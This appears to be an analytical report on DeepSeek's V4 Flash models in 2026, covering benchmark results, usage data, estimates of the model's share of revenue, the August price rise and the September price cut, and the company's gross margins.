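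DeepSeek updated the model on 17 October. The update changed only the weights, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, which is software for running language models. DeepSeek wanted the model to finish tasks faster and with shorter output, but *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster* (Riley, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose how much shorter. Shorter output would lower the cost of a task even if the cost per token stayed the same.

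### DeepSeek's own test results

DeepSeek tested the V4 preview itself and published the scores in *DeepSeek-V4*. V4 Flash nearly matched V4 Pro on SWE-Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software projects, scoring 79.0% to V4 Pro's 80.6%. It was further behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, scoring 56.9% to V4 Pro's 67.9%. The gap was widest on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, where V4 Flash scored 34.1% and V4 Pro 57.9%. DeepSeek attributes this gap to V4 Flash's smaller size, since a model with more parameters can retain more facts.

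These results suggest why a small model could sell well to programmers. A coding agent can look up most of what it needs in the project's files, so a poor memory for facts matters less than it would in a chatbot.

The later versions did much better on agent tasks. All the scores below are percentages that DeepSeek published between July and October 2026, including those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5:

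| Test | V4 Flash 0731 | V4 Pro, August | V4.1 Flash, September | V4.1 Flash, October | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7 | 87.9 | 90.6 | – | 89.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 31.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 54.4 | 62.7 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam (general agent tasks) | 25.2 | 25.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 28.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), text only | 37.8 | 42.7 | 39.1 | 44.0 | – |

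V4.1 Flash appears to have caught up with Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but that test does little to distinguish the models in DeepSeek's comparison, which all scored between 82% and 91%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is much harder, Opus 5 was 20 points ahead in September. DeepSeek also wrote that V4.1 Flash can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, although it did not reach 95% on any agent test in the company's own table.

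Some of the differences come from how DeepSeek ran the tests. An agent needs a harness, a program that passes files to the model and carries out its commands. DeepSeek tried V4.1 Flash with eight harness configurations, and its DeepSWE score ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%, the figure shown in the table. The improvement over 0731 is probably real, since even the lowest score beats the older model's 54.4%. The October gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is harder to interpret because DeepSeek had switched from its own harness to Anthropic's Claude Code.

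The version of a test can affect scores as much as the harness. DeepSeek reported that V4 Flash scored 25.1% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, in July and 37.7% in its September comparison. V4 Flash's scores on several other tests were identical in both, so DeepSeek had probably changed the test or the setup rather than the model. The preview scored 56.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0731 scored 82.7% on version 2.1, but because the test versions differ, these scores do not show how much the new post-training helped.

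Customers also have to pay for a lot of output to get these scores. DeepSeek ran the tests at the highest reasoning effort setting, which lets the model write at length before it acts. Raising V4.1 Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its DeepSWE score from 66.0% to 74.2%, but the model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens across DeepSeek's tests. Most customers with everyday tasks would do better with a middle setting, which DeepSeek recommends.

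### Outside results and newer models

Independent tests support the claim that 0731 was a strong model for its size. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that it outscored the larger V4 Pro on those tests and cost a fraction as much as proprietary models of comparable intelligence.

*DeepSeek V4-Flash*, a page by the model-hosting company Doubleword, lists the preview at 34.3 on version 4.3 of an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The index changes between versions, so this score is comparable only with others on version 4.3. Doubleword stopped offering the preview on 30 October, seven weeks after DeepSeek retired V4 Flash from its own API, and recommended 0731 as its replacement.

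The evidence for V4.1 Flash is thinner. DeepSeek's launch notice cites tests "by multiple parties" that put the model ahead of V4 Pro, but does not name any of them. Even in DeepSeek's own published figures, Claude Opus 5 still led on seven of the eleven tests after the October update, by Riley's count, and by almost 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

Stronger rivals than Opus 5 were available. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek names Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as top-tier models and concedes that a gap remains on the hardest tasks, but its results table includes neither. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer versions, so V4.1 Flash is probably further behind the best models in December 2026 than the table suggests. The gap may not matter much to customers for routine coding, where V4.1 Flash scores close to much more expensive models.

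## Estimating how much of the growth came from V4 Flash

DeepSeek has not published revenue by model, so outsiders can only estimate V4 Flash's revenue from its release dates, usage and prices. By a rough estimate, it brought in between two fifths and a little over half of DeepSeek's revenue from January to July 2026. Its share of the growth is harder to estimate, because some of its customers had already been paying DeepSeek for an older model.

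### What the news reports claimed

DonanımHaber's Turkish summary describes V4 Flash as one of the influences on DeepSeek's big leap in 2026. 凤凰网 wrote that the revenue growth reflected a growing preference for DeepSeek's open models, and that the V4 series, especially V4 Flash, was popular with developers for its low cost and high performance. The Standard summarised the same story without mentioning V4 Flash, and in July The Information had credited API sales in general. No outlet appears to have published a figure for V4 Flash's share of revenue.

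The claim that the growth came from V4 Flash can mean that customers paid DeepSeek a lot of money for the model, or that DeepSeek would have earned much less without it. Suppose a customer spent 1,000 yuan a month on V3.2 in March and 1,500 yuan a month on V4 Flash in June. V4 Flash then brought in 1,500 yuan a month but raised DeepSeek's monthly revenue by at most 500 yuan.

### The release dates

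DeepSeek began offering the V4 Flash preview on 24 April, so it could earn money from the model on 99 of the 212 days from January to July. Version 0731 was available on only one of those days.

Most of the excitement about V4 Flash came after version 0731. Shen (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'*, collected enthusiastic posts from the first days of August. One user paid $0.31 to run version 0731 on long, difficult tasks for a whole day, after paying $35 the week before for similar tasks on Kimi K3 and similarly priced models. Such posts are good advertising, but the payments they describe are very small and don't count toward the January to July total.

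The preview, however, was available long enough to affect revenue, because a fast-growing company earns most of its money at the end of the period. If DeepSeek's sales grew steadily by 68% a month, as in one of the two scenarios above, about $59 million of the $70.7 million came in from 24 April onwards. If sales were flat until April and then jumped, the figure is about $67 million. V4 Flash can't have earned more than these amounts, which also include sales of V4 Pro.

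The dates don't show that V4 Flash caused the growth. If sales grew steadily, they were rising just as fast in February as in June, and the release of V4 made no visible difference.

### Usage on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models from many companies, has the longest public record of how much developers used V4 Flash. It publishes weekly token counts. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* analysed logs of over 450 trillion tokens from 1 January to 14 June 2026. DeepSeek's share of all tokens was just under 10% at the start of the year and fell to 5% as the use of agents grew rapidly in February and March. After the V4 release, it rose to nearly 20% by early June.

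By the end of May, V4 Flash accounted for 70% of the DeepSeek tokens that agents used on the platform. People who typed their own questions mostly stayed with V3.2.

Later figures come from VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek's radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley's token moat* for a week in May, Digital Today for mid-June, and Wallstreetcn's *Over 7 Trillion! DeepSeek V4 Flash Tops Global Weekly Usage* (2026) for the end of July. Sacra gives totals for all of DeepSeek's models in January, July and August.

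| Week in 2026 | DeepSeek models (trillion tokens) | V4 Flash alone (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 January | 0.31 | Not yet released |
| Late May | Nearly 6 (top three models) | – |
| Mid-June | – | 4.63 |
| From 27 July | 10.5 | 7.22 |
| From 3 August | 17.3 | – |

V4 Flash accounted for about 69% of DeepSeek's tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of July. The 65% jump the following week came after the release of version 0731 and falls outside the period covered here.

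Sacra treats the 34-fold rise from January to July as support for the revenue figures. Its own run-rate estimates rose by a similar factor, from $12 million to $450 million. But the match may be a coincidence, since a shift towards agents should have raised the share of cached input and so lowered the average revenue per token.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual sample. VentureBeat cites conservative estimates that it handles about 3% of the world's token traffic. OpenRouter's logs exclude developers who buy directly from DeepSeek but include hobbyists, who by June were sending nearly a third of their tokens to DeepSeek models.

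DeepSeek does not necessarily earn money from V4 Flash use on OpenRouter, because other companies can serve the model too. The cheapest offer there in June was $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens. Both prices were about a third below DeepSeek's own, so it presumably came from another host.

That host may not have been the cheapest for a coding agent. If it gave no discount for cached input, the sample workload of 97 million cached input, 3 million new input and 1 million output tokens would have cost $9.18 there, compared with $0.97 at DeepSeek. Developers who checked the price of cached input had a strong reason to choose DeepSeek's own servers. OpenRouter's analysis doesn't give the split between hosts, so DeepSeek's share of the traffic is unknown.

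### Purchases by American businesses

Data from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, have an advantage over token counts because they record payments. *Top SaaS Vendors on Ramp (June 2026)* (Kharazian, 2026) put DeepSeek first on a monthly list of trending software suppliers, which tracks companies that Ramp's customers are paying for the first time. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had not expected this and stressed that the firms were paying DeepSeek directly, not just running its open models themselves.

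The list measures momentum and is a poor guide to size. DeepSeek's share of American businesses had peaked at 0.3% after the release of R1 in early 2025, then fallen to 0.1%. In a sample of 50,000 businesses, roughly the size of Ramp's, those shares would be 150 and 50 companies. WinBuzzer's *DeepSeek Leads Ramp Trending Software List as Firms Weigh Cheaper AI* (2026) gives 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI on the same index. Kharazian doubted that the new interest would last, since American firms have security and competitive concerns about sending data to DeepSeek.

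Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looked at platforms that serve models from many developers, including DeepSeek. In June, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. Of these, 96.4% also used OpenAI or Anthropic, so they were adding cheaper models rather than switching to them. They paid the platforms, and DeepSeek earned nothing when a platform ran the open weights on its own machines.

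Ramp's customers are American, so its data don't cover DeepSeek's home market. The data also don't show which model a company bought. A firm that first paid DeepSeek in May might have been attracted by V4 Flash or by V4 Pro's recent permanent price cut.

### Eight trillion tokens in a day

On 1 August, users of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, put 8 trillion tokens through V4 Flash, more than OpenRouter recorded for the model in the week from 27 July to 2 August. Users paid for 3 trillion of those 8 trillion tokens and got the other 5 trillion under a free allowance. TechNode warns that such figures measure activity on one platform, not DeepSeek's total usage.

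This figure also dates from one day after the period covered by the revenue total, but it still gives some idea of usage in July. According to Shen, usage on OpenCode rose by about 30% after the official launch. If the 8 trillion includes that rise, the preview had been handling around 6 trillion tokens a day.

The Chinese technology outlet APPSO reports in *DeepSeek 给大模型划出的「斩杀线」，斩的到底是什么* (2026) that the 3 trillion tokens came through a paid plan called OpenCode Go, so developers paid OpenCode. DeepSeek earned money from those tokens only if OpenCode bought the service from DeepSeek, and neither company's published figures show whether it did. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek earned anything from the free tokens. OpenCode may have paid DeepSeek to run the model for them, or DeepSeek may have run it for free as a promotion.

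### From tokens to yuan

V4 Flash was so cheap that even trillions of tokens brought in little money. 凤凰网 lists the new prices of August with the percentage increases, and dividing one by the other gives the old prices. They were 0.02 yuan per million tokens of cached input, 1 yuan for new input and 2 yuan for output. The sample workload therefore cost:

97 × 0.02 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6.94 yuan

At 6.94 yuan per 101 million tokens, a trillion tokens cost about 69,000 yuan. OpenCode's 3 trillion paid tokens would have brought DeepSeek about 206,000 yuan, or roughly $31,000, that day if it had served all of them at full price.

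A run rate of $450 million, the middle of the range The Information reported in July, means sales of about 8.3 million yuan a day. To earn that from V4 Flash alone, with the same mix of tokens, DeepSeek would have had to sell about 120 trillion tokens a day.

OpenRouter handled 56.8 trillion tokens across all models in the last week of July, or about 8 trillion a day. If that was 3% of the world's traffic, the world used about 270 trillion tokens a day, and V4 Flash would have needed to process nearly half of them. This is hard to believe for July but not absurd for later in the year, since DeepSeek reported about 92 trillion tokens of daily usage for its own agent software in November.

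The cached share matters a great deal here, and DeepSeek's real traffic surely included chatbots, document processing and other work with fewer repeats than the sample workload. VentureBeat quotes Val Bercovici of the storage company WEKA, who puts cached input at 80% to 90% of the tokens that agents use. If *c* is the cached share of the 100 million input tokens, the workload costs 102 − 98*c* yuan. The table applies this formula to several shares:

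| Cached share of input | Price of the workload (yuan) | 3 trillion tokens (million yuan) | Tokens needed per day for a $450 million run rate (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 6.94 | 0.21 | 120 |
| 90% | 13.80 | 0.41 | 61 |
| 80% | 23.60 | 0.70 | 35 |
| 50% | 53.00 | 1.57 | 16 |

Before August, DeepSeek earned most of its V4 Flash revenue from new input. It had priced cached input at almost nothing, so at a cached share of 80%, cached input made up only 7% of the bill. Bercovici also argued that the price of cached input makes the other prices almost irrelevant, but the opposite was true for V4 Flash in this period.

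At the same prices, the publicly reported usage can account for only a small part of DeepSeek's revenue. Suppose that OpenRouter's users had used 7.22 trillion V4 Flash tokens every week since 24 April, that OpenCode's users had paid for 3 trillion every day, and that DeepSeek had served all of them at full price. Even under these generous assumptions, the two platforms would have brought in about 27 million yuan by the end of July at a cached share of 97%, or 6% of the reported 475 million. At a cached share of 80%, the total would have been about 93 million yuan, or 20%.

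If the reported revenue is right, most of it came from customers whose usage nobody outside DeepSeek has measured. These customers presumably bought directly from DeepSeek, and many were probably in China.

### V4 Pro's share of the money

V4 Pro had fewer users, but DeepSeek earned more per token from it. Before the August price rise, DeepSeek charged 0.025 yuan per million tokens of cached input, 3 yuan for new input and 6 yuan for output. At those prices the sample workload cost 17.43 yuan, about 2.5 times as much as on V4 Flash.

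OpenRouter's 5 August ranking, as reported by Wallstreetcn, gives a rough split of revenue between the two models. In the latest week, the April version of V4 Flash processed 6.92 trillion tokens, its 0731 version 3.45 trillion, and V4 Pro 2.97 trillion, or 22% of the two models' tokens. If both models had the sample workload's mix, then at pre-August prices V4 Pro would have brought in 42% of the revenue and V4 Flash 58%.

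Version 0731 hardly existed during the seven months, and leaving out its tokens lowers V4 Flash's share to 48%. The cached share makes little difference this time because it affects both models. If the cached share is 80%, the range is 45% to 55% instead of 48% to 58%.

V4 Flash accounted for an estimated $28 million to $39 million, or 40% to 55% of DeepSeek's revenue for the seven months. The dollar estimate is 48% to 58% of the $59 million to $67 million that came in after 24 April.

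OpenRouter's users may differ from DeepSeek's own customers, and it is hard to tell whether this makes the estimate for V4 Flash too high or too low. Small hosts can run V4 Flash far more easily than the much larger V4 Pro, so other companies probably served a larger share of OpenRouter's V4 Flash tokens than of its V4 Pro tokens, which would make the estimate too high. But DeepSeek automatically moved programs that used its older model names to V4 Flash, and the estimate would be too low because these direct customers don't appear on OpenRouter.

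DeepSeek also cut V4 Pro's price by 75% during the period, first as a temporary discount and then permanently in May. If the cut applied equally to all three prices, the sample workload cost about 70 yuan before the discount, ten times the price on V4 Flash. DeepSeek may therefore have earned a good deal from V4 Pro's first customers even with little traffic.

It is unclear whether the cut then raised or lowered V4 Pro's revenue. At a quarter of the old price, DeepSeek had to sell four times as many tokens to earn the same amount. V4 Pro ranked sixth on OpenRouter in both May and early August, so it kept its place in a growing market, but its rank before the discount would be more useful.

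### The spread of coding agents

DeepSeek also benefited from a shift to agents that it did not cause. Around 1 February, agents overtook people as the main users of tokens on OpenRouter, and an agent's request uses about 15 times as many tokens as a person's. Any company with a suitable model could expect much more traffic.

This wave accounts for most of the rise in DeepSeek's tokens, at least arithmetically. DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter grew 34-fold between early January and late July, while its share of the platform only doubled, from 9% to 18%. If Sacra's and OpenRouter's figures are comparable, the platform's overall growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 17.

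But V4 still mattered a good deal. In February and March, when agents were already spreading fast, DeepSeek's share was falling. If its share had stayed at the low of 5%, DeepSeek would have had about 2.8 trillion tokens in the last week of July instead of 10.5 trillion. By that comparison, almost three quarters of its traffic that week depended on having V4. Without V4, the loss might have been even larger, because V3.2 would have had to compete with rivals' newer models.

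Both calculations are correct. Growth in the market and growth in DeepSeek's share multiply each other, so V4 added much more revenue in a year when agents were spreading than it would have in 2025. V4 Flash suited this demand particularly well because it was good enough for agent work and cheap enough for developers to leave running.

DeepSeek's revenue grew tenfold partly because it was very low in 2025. If the company had earned 200 million yuan that year, the same 2026 revenue would have been only 2.4 times as much.

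### How much V4 Flash added

The table estimates how much V4 Flash added to DeepSeek's revenue on both growth paths by taking V4 Flash's sales and subtracting what DeepSeek would have sold without it. The calculation assumes that V3.2's sales would otherwise have stayed at their level of 24 April, and it subtracts all of them because DeepSeek moved V3.2's customers to V4 Flash. DeepSeek's total revenue increase over 2025 is $63.6 million, from about $7.1 million to $70.7 million.

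| | Steady growth | Late jump |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from 24 April to 31 July | $59 million | $67 million |
| V4 Flash's part, at 48% to 58% | $28–34 million | $32–39 million |
| V3.2 sales that V4 Flash replaced | $23 million | $3 million |
| Added by V4 Flash | $5–11 million | $29–36 million |
| Share of the increase over 2025 | 9–18% | 45–56% |

Estimates of V4 Flash's share of the growth vary very widely, almost entirely because DeepSeek's revenue in the spring is uncertain. V4 Flash was the largest single cause of the growth if DeepSeek was selling $1 million a month when the model appeared, but if sales were already $7 million a month, the model took over a business that was already healthy.

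The late jump looks more likely. DeepSeek was losing share on OpenRouter until V4 came out, and the high run rate that The Information reported in July is easier to explain if most of the sales came late. Neither point is conclusive, because DeepSeek's traffic may have grown in February and March even as its share fell, and the July run rate is also questionable. DeepSeek's revenue for March and April would narrow the range far more than additional token counts.

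## Separating price from volume after the August price rise

DeepSeek raised the prices of both V4 models on 17 August 2026, between The Information's July report of a run rate below $500 million and its September report of $1 billion. The rise at least doubled what V4 Flash customers paid for a coding job like the sample workload, so DeepSeek could have doubled its run rate without selling any more tokens. The rise did not contribute to the tenfold growth, because DeepSeek earned the January to July revenue before the new prices took effect.

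### From the June plan to the August prices

DeepSeek had first planned a smaller rise. In an email to API users at the end of June, it said it would double prices at peak hours once the official version of V4 came out, which it expected in mid-July. The Next Web (2026) noted that off-peak prices would not change. The peak hours were 9 am to noon and 2 pm to 6 pm Beijing time, every day of the week.

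On 5 August, DeepSeek's price page still described peak pricing as a coming change with no start date, according to Karo Zieminski's *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (2026). The first official V4 model had already come out by then, without the surcharge. However, The Standard's *Deepseeks API to see significant price hike in near future* dated the introduction of time-of-day pricing plans to mid-July, and Zieminski found articles claiming that peak prices were already in force.

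The new prices took effect at 16:00 UTC on 16 August, according to DeepSeek's change log. That was midnight in Beijing, so the Chinese version of the log, *更新日志* (2026), gives the date as 17 August. The time difference also explains why *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) gives 16 August, while *DeepSeek raises API pricing for its V4 models* (Chen and Woo, 2026) gives 17 August.

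DeepSeek first warned customers of a larger rise on 6 August, when it announced a "significant" increase across its whole API but gave no amounts or date. It also advised developers to limit their deposits, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash低价斩杀线背后* (大模型之家, 2026). The advice was useful because 1,000 yuan paid for 144 sample workloads on V4 Flash at the old prices, but only 72 off-peak or 36 at peak after the rise.

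DeepSeek published the new prices on 13 August, together with the official V4 Pro. It said the change was meant "to allocate resources more reasonably" and to encourage customers to choose when they ran their tasks. 大模型之家 had already interpreted the warning of a price rise as rationing, arguing that cheap V4 Flash had attracted more requests than DeepSeek's servers could handle. The article gives no measurements of the overload, but a company with plenty of idle chips would have little reason to push customers to run tasks at night, so DeepSeek's own explanation also suggests a shortage. Tencent Cloud also raised prices twice that year, according to Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*.

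凤凰网 and TechNode give the same new prices in yuan. Prices in the table are per million tokens, and the last two columns show the new price divided by the old one.

| | Old price (yuan) | New off-peak price (yuan) | New peak price (yuan) | Off-peak multiple | Peak multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, cached input | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| V4 Flash, new input | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
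| V4 Flash, output | 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| V4 Pro, cached input | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 6 | 12 |
| V4 Pro, new input | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 |
| V4 Pro, output | 6 | 13.5 | 27 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The August price rise was much larger than the one planned in June. Under the June plan, the sample workload on V4 Flash would have cost 13.88 yuan at peak and stayed at 6.94 yuan off-peak. From 17 August, it cost 13.85 yuan off-peak, almost the same as the planned peak price.

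V4 Pro's customers had even more reason to be surprised. In May, Zhang reported in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* that the model would permanently cost a quarter of its original price. Less than three months later, DeepSeek raised the price anyway, as Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* pointed out. Output at peak times now cost 27 yuan per million tokens, more than the 24 yuan DeepSeek charged before the discount.

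DeepSeek softened the rise slightly within a week by charging off-peak prices all weekend from 23 August. The Standard reported this, and it also appears in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The change cut peak hours from 49 a week to 35, which is about a fifth of the week.

### The reported rise of 2.3 to 4.5 times

In September, 张 relayed The Information's figure that the cost of using DeepSeek's API had gone up by 2.3 to 4.5 times. Only output prices match that range, rising to 2.25 times their old level off-peak and 4.5 times at peak. New input rose to between 1.5 and 3 times its old price. Cached input rose to between 2.5 and 5 times on V4 Flash, and between 6 and 12 times on V4 Pro. Chen and Woo covered all the prices and reported increases of 50% to 1,100%, or 1.5 to 12 times the old price.

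Customers also pay for input, so neither range gives the change in an actual bill. The cost of the sample workload on V4 Flash rose from 6.94 yuan to 13.85 off-peak and 27.70 at peak, which is 2 and 4 times the old cost. On V4 Pro it rose from 17.43 yuan to 41.55 and 83.10, or 2.4 and 4.8 times the old cost. V4 Pro's bill rose more because its cached input had been almost as cheap as V4 Flash's, and since August all three of V4 Pro's prices have been exactly three times those of V4 Flash.

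The rise was smaller for customers who repeated less of their input. If *c* is the cached share of the 100 million input tokens, the V4 Flash bill went from 102 − 98*c* yuan to 154.5 − 145*c* yuan off-peak, and to twice that at peak. At a cached share of 80%, the new bill was 1.6 times the old one off-peak and 3.3 times at peak. The increase was slightly larger for customers who paid in dollars, whose bill for the sample workload went from $0.97 to $2.00 off-peak and $4.00 at peak.

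### The price cut of September

The August prices for V4 Flash lasted less than four weeks. On 10 September DeepSeek replaced the model with V4.1 Flash, at lower prices. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), a million tokens cost 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for new input and 4 yuan for output off-peak, and twice as much at peak. Off-peak input was back at V4 Flash's old prices, while off-peak output cost twice as much as before the August rise.

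| Prices in force | Sample workload, off-peak (yuan) | Sample workload, peak (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, until 16 August | 6.94 | 6.94 |
| V4 Flash, from 17 August | 13.85 | 27.70 |
| V4.1 Flash, from 10 September | 8.94 | 17.88 |

The sample workload became 35% cheaper overnight. DeepSeek wrote in its launch notice, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, that the new model cost less to run and the company was passing on the savings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives off-peak prices of $0.003, $0.15 and $0.60, which put the workload at $1.34.

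V4 Pro kept its August prices after DeepSeek dropped its plan to redirect the model's customers to V4.1 Flash. A customer who chose to switch would have cut the off-peak cost of the sample workload from 41.55 yuan to 8.94 yuan, about half of what the same job had cost on V4 Pro in July.

DeepSeek doesn't appear to have changed its model prices since the August rise. It kept them unchanged when it updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October, and the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 listed no headlines about a later change up to 2 December. DeepSeek started selling other services in the autumn, including web search and speech recognition, so its newest revenue may no longer come only from model tokens.

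### How much volume a doubled run rate needs

Revenue is average price multiplied by volume. At August's prices, the sample workload costs twice as much as before if all use is off-peak, and four times as much if all use is at peak. If revenue doubles, volume is therefore unchanged in the first case and halved in the second.

Actual use was a mix of peak and off-peak. If customers had spread their requests evenly over the week, about 21% would have fallen in peak hours. The share was probably higher for Chinese office workers, because the peak hours cover most of their working day. In New York, according to Zieminski, the same hours run from 9 pm to midnight and from 2 am to 6 am, so American customers could do a normal day's work at off-peak prices. In Copenhagen, the second peak period runs from 8 am to noon, so Europeans paid peak prices for work done in those hours.

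The implied change in volume also depends on which days' sales went into the September run rate, and no report gives them. Liang may have used the whole of August, when the old prices applied for half the month; the weeks from 17 August to 9 September, when the full rise applied; or the days after that, when V4.1 Flash's lower prices applied. For each case, the table gives the change in volume since July that would exactly double the run rate. The figures count only the Flash models and assume the sample workload's mix of tokens and constant daily volume within each period.

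| Sales behind the September run rate | All off-peak | Spread evenly over the week | Half at peak | All at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of August | +35% | +19% | +2% | −18% |
| 17 August to 9 September | 0% | −17% | −33% | −50% |
| From 10 September | +55% | +28% | +4% | −22% |

The same billion-dollar headline figure is therefore consistent with anything from half to one and a half times July's volume. The bottom-left and top-left figures, which would be good news for DeepSeek, assume that nobody used the API during Chinese office hours. If half of all use was at peak times, volume was roughly flat at best.

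Three of the assumptions could change these figures. The first is the July run rate, which was between $400 million and $500 million. The table uses the top of that range. If the run rate started at $400 million, it grew 2.5-fold, so volume would have been a quarter higher in every case, and the 17% fall would become a 4% rise.

Including V4 Pro lowers the volume estimates. Suppose that each model brought in half of July's revenue, which is close to the earlier estimate, and that customers spread their use evenly over the week. At August's prices, total volume would then have fallen by 24% instead of 17%. After 10 September, it would have fallen by 10% instead of rising by 28%, because V4 Pro did not get a price cut. This assumes that V4 Pro's customers stayed with it, but the price gap gave them a strong reason to move to V4.1 Flash.

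The estimate of August's volume is higher if a smaller share of input was cached. With 80% of input cached and use spread evenly, August's prices were almost exactly double the old ones on average, so volume would have been about the same as in July.

Under ordinary assumptions, the price rise alone could account for the doubling. Volume may also have grown, but the two run rates don't show that it did.

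Volume may have fallen sharply from a peak in early August. DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter jumped 65% in the week after version 0731 came out, while the old prices still applied. If its total volume rose by as much, a level 17% below July's would be about half the early August peak. This comparison is a reason for caution rather than an estimate of lost business, because OpenRouter handles a small part of the market and some of the jump probably came from curiosity about a new model.

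### What Liang told investors

Liang told investors that the price rise had not driven customers away and that demand was still strong. In 199IT's version, the first claim is that the customer base had not shrunk. That can be true even if customers used far fewer tokens.

Suppose a developer ran ten sample workloads a month on V4 Flash in July and paid 69 yuan, then ran only five in late August, all at peak, and paid 139 yuan. DeepSeek would have kept the customer and doubled its revenue from them, but sold half as much. If every customer had done the same, Liang's statement would have been accurate and the run rate would have doubled. The customer base could also have stayed stable while some customers left, if new ones replaced them.

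Sceptics can therefore accept what Liang said and still attribute the growth to repricing. 199IT attributes part of the growth to the August rise, and 张 calls the rise one of the important factors, but neither estimates how much it contributed. Even if the sceptics are right, that would not be bad for DeepSeek, since a company that at least doubles its prices and loses little business was probably charging too little. But the growth would be harder to repeat, because DeepSeek can't keep doubling its prices while other companies offer the same open models.

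Token use could also fall without customers getting less work done. On the day it announced the new prices, DeepSeek introduced a choice of three levels of reasoning effort for both V4 models. A customer could respond to the higher output price by choosing a lower level and complete the same simple task with fewer tokens. Customers could also move jobs to the evening, which would halve the bill for those jobs without changing the number of tokens.

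### The effect of the September cut on the billion-dollar figure

If Liang based the $1 billion run rate on sales before 10 September, the September price cut makes it a poor guide to the months that followed. V4 Flash's customers moved automatically to V4.1 Flash and its lower prices. If they had accounted for all of DeepSeek's revenue and had kept using the same number of tokens, the run rate would have dropped to about $650 million the next day. If they had accounted for half, it would have dropped to about $820 million. DeepSeek would have needed a good deal more usage to stay at $1 billion.

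The figure would be more impressive if it came from sales after 10 September, because DeepSeek would have reached $1 billion at the lower prices and more of the growth since July would have come from volume. It is unclear from the reports whether it did. Liang spoke to investors shortly before 24 September, so he could have had about two weeks of sales data at the new prices, but August was the latest month with complete accounts.

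### The data that would decide

Daily revenue figures for August and September would largely separate the effects of price and volume, because DeepSeek changed its prices at known hours. Customers can't rewrite their programs overnight, so if revenue doubled immediately on 17 August, almost all of the increase would be due to price. A slow rise over the following weeks would suggest new use. The drop on 10 September would be a second test, although it coincided with the launch of a better model.

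DeepSeek's billed token counts for July and September, broken down by model, token type, and peak and off-peak hours, would give a more exact answer. Analysts could price July's tokens at September's rates, then subtract July's actual revenue to find the effect of price. The rest of the growth would come from volume and from changes in what customers bought.

The closest thing to such a figure is the roughly 92 trillion tokens a day that DeepSeek reported in November for its own agent software. If customers had paid V4.1 Flash's full prices for all these tokens, with the sample workload's mix, DeepSeek would have taken in about $440 million a year at off-peak rates, or twice that at peak rates. This suggests that volume was very large by November. But DeepSeek launched the software only on 13 August, according to 鉅亨網, so there is no July figure for comparison.

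To check Liang's statement, investors would need to know how many of July's paying customers were still paying in September, and how many tokens those customers used in each month.

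## Working out the gross margin

From January to July 2026, DeepSeek had a gross margin of 82.9% on its API but only 44.6% across the whole company, The Standard reported, citing The Information. Of every 100 yuan of revenue, DeepSeek had about 83 left after paying to serve its API customers. It then spent another 38 on something that earned little or nothing, most likely the free chatbot, although no report confirms this.

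### How both margins can be true

At a gross margin of 44.6%, direct costs were 55.4% of revenue, or about 263 million of the 475 million yuan. If all the revenue came from the API, which is close to what 张 reported, the API's 82.9% margin puts its cost at 17.1% of revenue, or about 81 million yuan. The remaining 182 million yuan of direct costs must have come from something else.

| January to July 2026 | Revenue (million yuan) | Direct costs (million yuan) | Gross profit (million yuan) |
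|---|---|---|---|
| API | 475 | 81 | 394 |
| Everything else | 0 | 182 | −182 |
| Whole company | 475 | 263 | 212 |

The result barely changes if the API brought in somewhat less than all the revenue. If it brought in 90%, the API would have cost 73 million yuan and everything else 190 million.

Most of the 182 million yuan probably went on the free app, because the app uses computing time without earning anything. A leaked transcript, if genuine, lends this some support. It circulated in late July and covers a four-hour meeting between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang, who calls consumer users a pure cost for now and says the company keeps them because they may be useful later. According to a note at the top, neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the text. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* passes on a report that the leak made Liang furious enough to pause a funding round. If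 that report is right, the transcript is more likely to be genuine.

The sum is also about the right size. It works out to about $128,000 a day, taking 182 million yuan over 212 days at The Information's exchange rate. In early 2025, DeepSeek estimated that running its models for all users, free and paying, cost $87,072 a day.

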